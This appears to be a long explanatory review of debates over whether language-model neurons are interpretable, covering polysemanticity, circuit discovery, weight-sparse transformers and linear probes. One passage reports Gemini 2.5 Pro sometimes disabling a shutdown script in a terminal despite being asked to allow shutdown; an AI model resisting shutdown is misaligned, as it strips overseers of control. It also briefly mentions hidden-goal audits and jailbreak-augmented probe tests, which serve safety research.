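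Cammarata explains neurons with several triggers by "recursive generalization" rather than superposition. He argues that during training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would find two triggers that seem unrelated. Another neuron fired mostly on "pr" but also on some web addresses in base64 code. Cammarata thought this mixture was arbitrary until he decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words.

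The two accounts predict different things about training. Under recursive generalization, "diy" should appear before "do it yourself", because it links the two ends of the chain. Under superposition, a neuron could pick up any second concept that rarely occurs with its first. Cammarata says he has watched neurons develop and that his account held wherever he looked, including in the least readable neurons he could find in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1. Without that record of training, the idea would explain too much, because one can connect almost any two concepts with enough intermediate steps.

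Even if he is right about neurons, the question of superposition stays partly open. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists three ways neurons can respond to several features without superposition. The simplest needs only two neurons and two features. Suppose French text lies along the direction (0.71, 0.71) and legal text along (0.71, −0.71). Each neuron responds to both features, but this isn't superposition, because there are no more features than neurons and the directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere.

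Even when every neuron in a layer is readable, combinations of them can still represent further concepts. In Anthropic's one-layer model, the neuron closest to the Arabic latent could be interpreted as a clean neuron for "foreign text", but its activation alone could not have shown whether the model had recognised Arabic.

### What the 90% figure counts

Cammarata did a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main function, often with smaller related ones. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%.

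A neuron pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. It matters in Qwen3-32B because the model's neurons are gated. From a gate sum g and a second sum u, each neuron computes:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The gate therefore mostly determines whether the neuron fires, and u determines the sign of its activation.

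| Gate sum g | Second sum u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 7.86 |
| 4 | −2 | −7.86 |
| −4 | 2 | −0.14 |
| −4 | −2 | 0.14 |

The first two cases push the residual stream in opposite directions, possibly in response to quite different kinds of text, so Cammarata counts them separately. Only one pole of the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap studied is active in practice, because the neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative.

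Finding that 90% of poles are clean is a weaker result than finding that 90% of neurons are clean. A neuron that fired positively for chess and negatively for rainfall would count as two clean poles. If a neuron's two poles are independent, a 90% rate for poles means that both are clean in only 81% of neurons.

The percentage also depends on how strong an activation must be for the researcher to count it. One neuron in the audit fires strongly for the Titanic and weakly for other voyages, steam engines and technologies of the period. When Cammarata counts only strong activations, he estimates from small samples that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. He also attributes some apparent extra functions to his tools. The Titanic neuron often fires because the word "boat" is about to come next, but his tool missed this because it looked only at earlier text. He included a percentage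 because early reviewers felt lost without one, but he warns readers not to rely on it too heavily.

Cammarata has examined GPT-2 XL twice, which allows a fairer comparison over time. In his 2023 project at OpenAI, a language model wrote the explanations, and about 1.7% of the model's neurons, or about 5,200, counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Hindustan Times reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons, using current AI tools.

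Sampling error could move the newer figure by about four percentage points either way, which is small compared with the rise from 1.7%. The model's weights have not changed, so the whole increase must come from better tools or an easier standard. Separating the two would require scoring today's explanations by the 2023 measure. The larger increase, from 1.7% to 90%, also reflects a change of model and a switch from counting neurons to counting poles. thezvi, who calls the essay good work that is "in some ways overstated", also objects that these two figures are not directly comparable.

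According to IBTimes UK, Nanda thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata counts "do it yourself" as an offshoot of the "iy" neuron's one job, but a stricter judge would count two jobs. Cammarata replies that the exact number matters little compared with why two things share a neuron.

That reply works for a scientist who wants to know whether she can study the network without first decomposing it. It helps less with monitoring, because a developer who used the neuron to detect one phrase would get false alarms from the other, even if training connected the two in a sensible way.

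Chris Potts of Stanford University was harsher. He thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article of 19 October. Cammarata himself had called it a working hypothesis, and he told the magazine that some readers had taken his claims too far.

His employer, Goodfire, also has money at stake. It sells interpretability tools, and investors valued it at $1.25 billion in February 2026. It benefits if customers believe that models are readable, but it doesn't obviously need neurons to be the right unit. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with Goodfire's founder Eric Ho, credits Ho's team with disentangling superposition, which Cammarata now thinks the field misdiagnosed.

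### Switching off the weakest neurons

Goodfire followed the essay with measurements on 10 November. Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP. A router picks a few experts for each token, and a shared expert also processes every token.

The first experiment tested how many neurons the model needs at any one moment. For each token and layer, the researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of the activations in the chosen experts (320 out of 4,096) and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by 2.9%.

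The kept neurons change from token to token, so most of those switched off for one token may be essential for another. Removing the weakest activations also does less damage than removing a random 92%, because they contribute the least. If activations followed a bell curve, the strongest 7.8% would hold about 38% of the total squared size of all activations. A model left with so little of its signal would probably perform much worse than this one did, so the result still suggests that the experts' computation is concentrated in a few strong activations.

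A 2.9% difference in loss may not be small, because developers use a great deal of training compute to lower the loss by amounts like that. An average over ordinary text can also hide damage to a particular skill. Tigges and colleagues treat reasoning separately and restore it with what they call double-negative activations. These are apparently cases like the last row of the table above, where two negative sums produce a weak positive activation.

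The experiment also left the shared expert untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a LessWrong post of 28 November, recalculated the result with that expert included and found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. This is the expected figure if the shared expert has 512 neurons, since 320 + 512 is 18% of 4,096 + 512. Ranking all the neurons together reduces the share needed to stay within the same rise in loss to about 12%.

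### The same test on 23 models

The LessWrong post's main contribution is to repeat the experiment on other models. It measures how many neurons each model must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. It covers 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Six are mixtures of experts, and the other 17 are dense models, which use the whole MLP for every token.

In every dense family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needs about 20 times as many for each token.

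| Dense family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Cammarata expects larger models to have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise. The falling share of neurons needed per token is consistent with that, since a narrower neuron fires less often. But the number needed still rises, which makes it harder to explain a particular prediction. At one second per neuron, reading a short description of every neuron that the smallest Gemma 3 model needs for one token would take about four hours. For the largest it would take more than three days, and the reader would still not know how the neurons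 interact.

inneratom-ai also questions whether the neurons in experts are as selective as they look. A neuron seems very selective if its strongest activations all fall on a few distinct tokens. But an expert sees only the tokens that the router sends it, which may already resemble one another. To check this, the authors took two mixture-of-experts models and sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard clustering method, in place of the router. The neurons then looked almost as selective, so much of the tidiness came from the sorting. They have not run this check on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and they don't assume that the finding carries over.

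None of this tests whether the neurons are readable, because the number of neurons a model needs doesn't show whether a person can understand them. The post's title therefore goes further than its evidence, which concerns only how sparse the activity is. Its authors have promised a second study that will label neurons and test the 90% figure directly.

### From a neuron's circuits to its description

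Tigges and colleagues interpret a neuron by what it does in the network. For each strong activation, they trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons it affects. Each trace is a small circuit around the neuron. They then cluster similar circuits and call each cluster a mode.

Suppose a neuron fires on a hundred passages. In 97 of them, neurons for American places drive it and neurons for state names use its output. In the other three, neurons for storms drive it and different neurons use its output. The neuron has one common mode and one rare one. The paper describes a real neuron much like this, which stands for Colorado but has a rare mode for "tornado". Both words end in "ado", so they may be connected by spelling, as in Cammarata's "iy" example.

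Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important than the others. The remaining neurons had only a few modes, which the researchers could interpret. They concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning that they represent more than one thing.

Clustering by role avoids having to judge whether two topics are "related", but it can merge topics that a reader would keep apart, which makes a low count of modes more likely. It also requires deciding how different two circuits must be to count as separate modes. The analysis mostly leaves out weak activations, where stray meanings tend to accumulate. The researchers justify this by arguing that most of a neuron's influence comes from its most extreme activations, roughly the top 3% and bottom 3%.

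AI agents write the short descriptions by experimenting on each neuron, and the researchers then test the descriptions in several ways. In the detection test, a model used a description to judge whether the neuron would fire, and it was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Using random text makes the test fairly easy. A passage that activates the Colorado neuron will usually be about a different subject from a random passage, so even a vague description such as "places in America" might score well. Passages about Utah or New Mexico would make the test harder, because the judge would need to know exactly which topics activate the neuron.

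The judge can also be highly accurate and still raise many false alarms when the neuron seldom fires. Suppose the neuron fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the passages that activate it and 5% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 that activate the neuron and wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be correct.

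The simulation test is stricter. The researchers remove a neuron, which makes the model perform worse. Another model then guesses the neuron's activation on each token from the description alone, and the researchers insert these guesses in place of the real activations. If the description captures what the neuron contributes, the guesses should restore the lost performance. They recovered 73% of the performance that the researchers count as restorable.

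The 73% is measured against the best result the test's rules allow, which can be less than full recovery. If removing the neuron raises the loss by 0.010 and the best possible result would lower it by 0.008, a 73% score means lowering it by about 0.0058, or 58% of the total increase. The test also covers only strong activations, and the rest of the model runs normally, so errors in one simulated neuron don't combine with errors in thousands of others. Simulating a whole layer would be much harder. Still, this result is better evidence than the 95%, because a description that only sounded right would recover little of the loss.

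In a further test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that the descriptions identify what a neuron responds to most. The test reveals little about whether they also cover the rarer patterns a neuron responds to, because text aimed at the main pattern is enough to pass.

These experiments provide much of the evidence Potts said was missing when he complained that Cammarata had only a hunch, at least for strong activations in one model. They don't test his other point, that the underlying problems might be just as hard even if neurons are readable.

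### Circuits built from neurons

Earlier evidence that individual neurons can be read directly came from outside Goodfire. Arora and colleagues, at Stanford and the research organisation Transluce, released their circuit work in November 2025, almost a year before Cammarata's essay. They asked how many neurons are needed to account for one simple behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the right verb form after phrases such as "The parents" or "The secretaries near the cars".

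For each pair of forms, such as "are" and "is", they measured how strongly the model preferred the correct one. They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top few, and fixed all the others at their average activation. The result was a score called faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's preference − preference with everything fixed) / (full model's preference − preference with everything fixed)

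If the full model prefers the right form by 4 points, the circuit prefers it by 3.8, and a model with everything fixed has no preference, faithfulness is 95%. The researchers also ran the reverse test, fixing only the circuit to check that the preference disappeared. A circuit of about 200 neurons came close to a perfect score on both tests, and circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents were no smaller.

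Earlier comparisons favoured the autoencoders for two technical reasons. The first was that researchers had often represented the neurons by the MLP's output, which adds together the contributions of all the neurons. Measuring each neuron's activation before that addition made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was the method used to estimate each neuron's effect, and the remaining gap closed when Arora and colleagues adopted a better one.

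Two hundred neurons is far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands per token in the 23-model study, but the tasks are very different. The circuit only had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. The neurons outside it kept their average activations, and because the sentences were nearly identical, those averages already carried most of what the sentences had in common, including the fact that a verb comes next. The 23-model study required staying close to the original loss on ordinary text, which depends on far more of what the model knows.

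The researchers also revisited the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the chat-tuned version of the same model, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as identifying a city's state, and could change the answer by altering those neurons. Anthropic had earlier needed a trained substitute for the model's MLPs to trace that reasoning. Because neurons are parts of the model itself, an account built on them has no reconstruction error.

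Shone and Dunlap reached a compatible result through Anthropic's fellowship programme in November 2026. They looked at what neurons add to the residual stream and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. To make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

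Their 1% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. The "John" neuron passes a test based on its output, but a researcher who sorted its inputs would call it mixed. A developer who wants to know what the model is about to write may prefer the output test, but to find out what a prompt contains, she needs the inputs. Single neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, according to *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026).

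### Readable parts and an unread whole

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, thinks Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. *Media Monitor* reports his estimate that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata are estimating different things, so their numbers don't necessarily conflict. Cammarata is estimating how many poles have a describable main job. A model's inner workings also include the way its neurons act on one another, and a million neurons form about 500 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. There is no accepted unit for measuring how much of this researchers understand, so 0.01% is best taken as an expert's judgement that the work has barely begun.

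Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. He is nevertheless hopeful about the size of the task because he thinks each part researchers understand narrows down what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He therefore thinks explaining a whole network may be easier than explaining only the parts people care about most. His example is "deception", a useful first label that probably covers several finer mechanisms, which researchers would recognise only after mapping the parts around them.

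The circuit studies make the crossword analogy somewhat plausible, since researchers found neurons whose roles fit together in a chain of reasoning. But the studies covered short prompts with known answers, and the researchers already knew what a sensible solution would look like. Cammarata suggests that this kind of work might be most of what interpretability needs, though he labels the idea "highly speculative". The approach would fail if much of what a model does lacks a pattern that would let interpreted neurons narrow down the roles of their neighbours.

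## The view that no short explanation of the whole model exists

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott think that much of a model has no simple pattern to find. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they argue that researchers who work upwards from neurons and circuits are looking for a simplicity that isn't there. On this view, better tools won't solve the problem, because the complexity that makes models hard to read also makes them capable.

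### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that any explanation short enough for people to hold in their heads must leave out most of a leading model. The model's abilities lie in terabytes of weights, while a person can work with an explanation of about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. If a text that short captured what the model does, somebody could probably use it to build a far smaller and cheaper model, and nobody would have needed the large one. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

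Counting gives the argument some support, because almost no one-terabyte file can have a one-kilobyte description. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are at most 2^8,000 texts of that length, compared with 2^(8 trillion) possible one-terabyte files. But a trained model is not a random file. One sentence would explain a network of the same size that was trained only to copy its input. The size of the weights is therefore only an upper limit on how long a complete description needs to be.

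A short explanation can also be useful without containing enough detail to rebuild the model. A model that can name the capitals of 200 countries has to store 200 names, even if it looks them up by a simple procedure. An explanation could describe the procedure once and leave the names in a table. Nobody could rebuild the model from the description alone, but a developer could use it to predict how the model handles a question about capitals. Nobody knows how much of a large model can be explained this way.

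The argument is stronger for unusual cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott say that much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that risks often arise in those situations. A short account that correctly predicts a model's behaviour on 99.9% of prompts would still be wrong about a million prompts a day if the model answers a billion.

Short explanations can fail when the dataset or the format of the task changes. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model, but the pattern vanished on a different dataset. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but those neurons accounted for the behaviour less well when the format of the task changed slightly. These are failures of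 particular short explanations, so they don't prove that every short explanation of a single behaviour must fail.

An explanation of a model doesn't have to fit in one paragraph to be useful. Engineers can look up the part of an airliner's design they need, even though nobody holds the full design in their head. A million-page explanation could be useful in the same way if a computer could find the right ten pages. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) defends a similar hope, that people can fully reverse-engineer artificial networks with about as much effort as biological ones require.

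Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to study patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems rather than individual molecules. They call this representation engineering. Hendrycks helped develop it, so he has a stake in how it compares with other approaches. They point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one of them.

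### Whether a part has a meaning of its own

A very long explanation of a model is useful only if readers can understand each part without all the others. Holism about meaning casts doubt on whether they can. According to this philosophical view, an expression means what it does because of its relations to many or all other expressions in its language. Applied to a language model, it implies that a vector stands for "king" because of where it lies relative to the vectors for "queen", "prince" and everything else.

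The mathematics of the residual stream gives some reason to take this seriously. Leaving aside how some models rescale the stream, one could apply the same rotation to every vector in it, adjust the weights to compensate, and get exactly the same text from the model. The rotation would change the numbers in the stream but not the angles between the vectors. Rotating a layer's neurons, however, would change the results, because each neuron passes its own sum through a fixed function. The argument therefore does not count against Cammarata's view of neurons.

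In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) argues that the latents a sparse autoencoder uses to rebuild a vector are not necessarily parts of the vector's meaning. If they were, the vector for "king" could get its meaning from latents for masculine, royal and leader, without any reference to its neighbours, contrary to holism. He compares the latents to strips of paper. If every English word were printed on its own sheet and each sheet were cut into ten strips, many words could be rebuilt from shared strips, but no strip would be part of a word's meaning.

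He then looks at the four latents in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model that are noticeably active on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby Dick*. One responds to forms of "grow", one to words ending in "-ing", one to words that tend to precede "me" or "myself", and one to verbs about the body. The first carries most of the meaning, so the decomposition explains "growing" mainly by "grow". Larger dictionaries tend to add latents for combinations such as "red circle", so they don't get closer to basic ingredients either.

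Grindrod concludes that latents are units of meaning on the same level as words and belong to the same network of similarities. Holism therefore still holds, provided that the features can be counted. Between any two directions there is a third, so if every direction were a feature, the network would have infinitely many members. He thinks most intermediate directions mean nothing, since nobody would expect a concept halfway between salt and air conditioning. But Bhalla and colleagues found that positions between Wednesday and Thursday had graded effects on a model's predictions, so the condition seems less likely to hold for concepts like days and temperatures. Grindrod allows that some meanings, such as that of "tall", may be continuous.

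A model can still be explained if holism is true, and Grindrod doesn't claim otherwise. The 34 million latents in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet form about 578 trillion pairs, too many to describe one by one. But if a latent's ten nearest neighbours fixed most of its meaning, the list would shrink to 340 million relations, which a computer could search. A holist does have good reason to distrust a latent's label read in isolation.

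### How hard it is to find the smallest circuit

A short explanation of one behaviour might exist and still take too long to find. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this problem for networks made only of MLP layers. In one version, the task is to find a circuit within a given size limit that produces the network's output on a single input when all other neurons are deleted.

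A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose a network outputs "yes" when the contributions of its neurons add up to at least 2. Neuron A contributes 2, and neurons B and C contribute 1 each.

| Neurons kept | Total | Output | What could still go |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | yes | any one of them |
| A, B | 3 | yes | B, but not A |
| B, C | 2 | yes | nothing |
| A | 2 | yes | nothing |

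Someone who deletes neurons one at a time might delete A first and find that the output is still "yes". Deleting either B or C would then change the output, so the search ends with those two neurons when A alone would have been enough. Trying every combination would avoid this mistake, but 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ combinations. At a billion per second, testing them all would take about 40 trillion years.

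Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe there is none. If they are right, the problem is hard even for shallow networks, and no fast method can always find a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one.

A circuit that must match the network on every possible input is even harder to find, because checking a candidate is itself difficult. A network with 100 on-off inputs has about 10³⁰ possible combinations to check. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look right on the test prompts but fail on others. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), researchers have recently used formal verification to certify that a given circuit remains faithful under small changes to its input,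 a much weaker guarantee than faithfulness on all inputs.

Some related problems are easy. A fast method can find a circuit with at least one neuron that is known to be indispensable, even if others are superfluous, like A and B in the table. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular circuit-finding methods are good at finding such circuits, which would explain why they often give interesting results without finding the smallest circuit. Finding neurons that fire on one set of inputs and stay quiet on another is also easy, so the proofs are no obstacle to much of the work on single neurons.

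The hardness proofs concern the worst case. They show that any fast method would fail on some networks, but not that trained language models are among them. Software often solves large instances of other NP-complete problems, and researchers can translate the single-input circuit problem into one of those. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes the search easier, although they think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons just by ranking neurons, which suggests that some behaviours have manageable circuits. Nobody knows whether those circuits are the smallest, but a developer needs only one that is small enough to use.

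### Explanations written by machines

AI agents could write and search an explanation that is too long for people. They have already written the neuron descriptions that Tigges and colleagues tested. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) examines single weights rather than neurons, in two small transformers whose weights are nearly all zero and two ordinary dense ones.

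Their program sets each weight to zero in turn and records where in a body of text the model's predictions change most. A language model reads short extracts around those places and writes Python functions that predict when the weight matters. One function might return true whenever a word follows a quotation mark. The program collects 100 of these functions and tests each by experiment.

Suppose that removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010. If the program restores the weight only where a function predicts it matters, and the loss is then 0.002 above normal, the function has recovered 80% of the effect. If the program instead restores the weight everywhere else, and the loss is 0.009 above normal, those other places account for 10%. To pass, a function must have a first figure of at least 75% and a second of at most 25%. It must also pick out no more than half of the text, which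 rules out a function that is always true.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | On new text | Reliably, across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, trained on varied text | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

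All the percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. In Pythia-70m, 12% of the weights had a description that fitted the text it came from, but only one in thirty of those descriptions passed the strictest test. An agent that reported results only on the text it had read would have greatly overstated its success.

These experiments partly answer the question of who checks the machines, because a researcher can test an agent's claim about a single part without trusting the agent. Testing a whole model this way would take considerable work, since 100 guesses per weight would mean 3.2 trillion functions for a model with 32 billion weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also test only when a weight matters, not how weights work together.

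An explanation can also pass behavioural tests and still get the mechanism wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this for a kind of transcoder whose latents can contribute to several later layers. In a toy model with a known mechanism, the transcoder represented a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps. The equivalent for the Dallas question would be an account that goes straight from "Dallas" to "Austin" and leaves out Texas. The account would give the right answer, but a developer who edited the model's Texas step would get a result that the account didn't predict.

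Claims about a whole model are much harder to check. The claim "No part of this model works to deceive its users" covers every part and every input, so passing tests can't show that it holds in cases nobody has tried. People can't read a million pages of explanation, so they would have to rely on a summary written by an AI that nobody fully understands either. A second AI could check the summary for errors, but two models trained on similar data may well miss the same ones.

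### Models trained to be readable

Developers could train models that are easier to interpret instead of trying to explain complicated ones afterwards. OpenAI tried this in November 2025. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each neuron could then connect to only a few others, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept across many neurons.

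The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. For each task, they removed as many parts of the model as they could while still reaching a fixed level of accuracy, freezing each removed part at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit from the full model severely damaged performance on the task.

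One circuit closes a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It has 12 nodes, such as neurons and entries in the residual stream, and nine connections. An early MLP layer produces one signal that marks the opening quotation mark and another that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where the model picks the matching mark. This explanation fits in a paragraph, as Hendrycks and Hiscott require, but it covers only one very simple behaviour.

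A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, and another head compares the average with a threshold. This explanation let the researchers predict a failure on inputs they hadn't tested. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give 0.02, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

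The researchers chose these circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The explanation of the bracket circuit also leaves out 48 neurons and 11 attention channels that feed into it. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's Python model comes from this project, and only 15% of its nonzero weights had a reliable short description.

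The circuits may also not match what the full model does. Gao and colleagues admit that the circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, in which researchers replace a supposedly irrelevant activation with any value it takes on other text, not just its average. In February 2026, Jacob Drori reproduced their main results in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* and presented evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's computations.

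Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, for both training and use. If a dense model cost $100 million to train, an equally capable sparse one would cost $10 billion to $100 billion. This is partly because graphics chips are fastest on solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Gao calls the cost of training "terrible" in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, and says he accepts the downside of having to train a special model in order to get clean circuits.

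Later work has reduced some of these drawbacks, but only in small models. In Drori's sparse model, in the table above, a dense output stage recovers some of the lost ability. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains an existing model further until its attention is sparse. In GPT-2, only 40 to 50% of the most important attention heads were the same before and after this training, so an explanation of the new model may not hold for the old one. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) uses a five-layer model trained on children's stories, and the model's neurons track grammar, characters' states and simple story conventions. A model of that size can't represent abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world, so the experiment can't show whether those would be readable too.

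*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (leogao, 2025) announced OpenAI's results on the Alignment Forum. In response, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method could scale to a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues concede that explanations of complex behaviour would be extremely large even if all goes well, and that people might need automated tools to make sense of them. They also allow that capable models may work in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", which is close to Hendrycks and Hiscott's view.

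Their sparse models may still help to explain dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with translators between the two at each layer. They then changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar edit to the signal that a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

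Coupling a sparse model to a frontier model on every task would take too much compute, so Gao and colleagues suggest doing it only for a narrow set of tasks, such as those involving deception or refusal. They think this could support a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, even if it doesn't reverse-engineer the frontier model's behaviour.

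## The view that partial readings are enough for particular jobs

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to try to reverse-engineer whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in late 2025, explains why they stopped. Sparse autoencoders still leave a large reconstruction error that shows no sign of going away. When researchers switch off part of a network, backup components make the results harder to interpret. The behaviour that now matters most comes from large models working through long chains of thought and many steps, where most existing techniques work poorly.

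The team now picks a safety problem and finds a measurable task to stand in for it, which it calls a proxy task. One such task is to give a model a hidden goal and see whether researchers who don't know the goal can uncover it. The team tries the simplest methods first and turns to complicated ones only when the simple ones fail. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk on 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

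Sometimes the simplest method is to read the model's chain of thought instead of its internals. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked through maths problems in a computer terminal after a warning that the machine would shut down before the model had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When the researchers added a line giving the shutdown absolute precedence, the model complied every time.

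A proxy task can also mislead. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a badly chosen test and still miss every strategic lie. The team still considers full reverse-engineering one bet among several, and argues that its results should be judged by the same practical tests.

Some researchers think this standard will discourage the most valuable work. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. The team's favourite example, the work by Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, partly supports the first commenter. The group began that work out of curiosity, and Lindsey finds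 objective tasks more useful for checking a result than for guiding the search.

### How a probe works

The pragmatists' standard tool is the linear probe. To train one, researchers collect prompts that have some property, such as harmful intent, and prompts that lack it. They run the language model on each prompt and save an activation vector h, often from the last token. The probe multiplies h by a list of weights w, adds a constant b and turns the result into a probability:

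p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w and b to lower a penalty. The penalty is −ln p for a prompt that has the property and −ln(1 − p) for one that lacks it. If w·h + b is 2, then p is 0.88, and the penalty is 0.13 for a harmful prompt and 2.13 for a harmless one.

A probe may find information that the model doesn't use. Suppose the activation vector has one entry for whether a request is harmful and another for whether it is in French, and only the first entry affects whether the model refuses. A probe could identify French prompts perfectly from the second entry, but setting that entry to zero would never change whether the model refuses. If every harmful prompt in its training data were in French, a probe for harm might rely on the French entry and miss harmful requests in English.

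A developer who only wants to flag dangerous requests may not care whether the model uses the information a probe detects, as long as the probe keeps working. She does need to know that the probe will work on prompts unlike those it was trained on. The same probe would be a poor guide to why the model refuses a request, or to what would happen if she changed the activation.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

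If the latents of a sparse autoencoder match the concepts a model uses, a probe built from a few of them should depend less on accidental patterns like the French prompts. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of this on the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B.

They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect harmful intent. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards) to some harmful prompts. They also placed some harmful text inside innocent requests, such as a request to count its words. The final test used prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and innocent requests that the probes had not seen.

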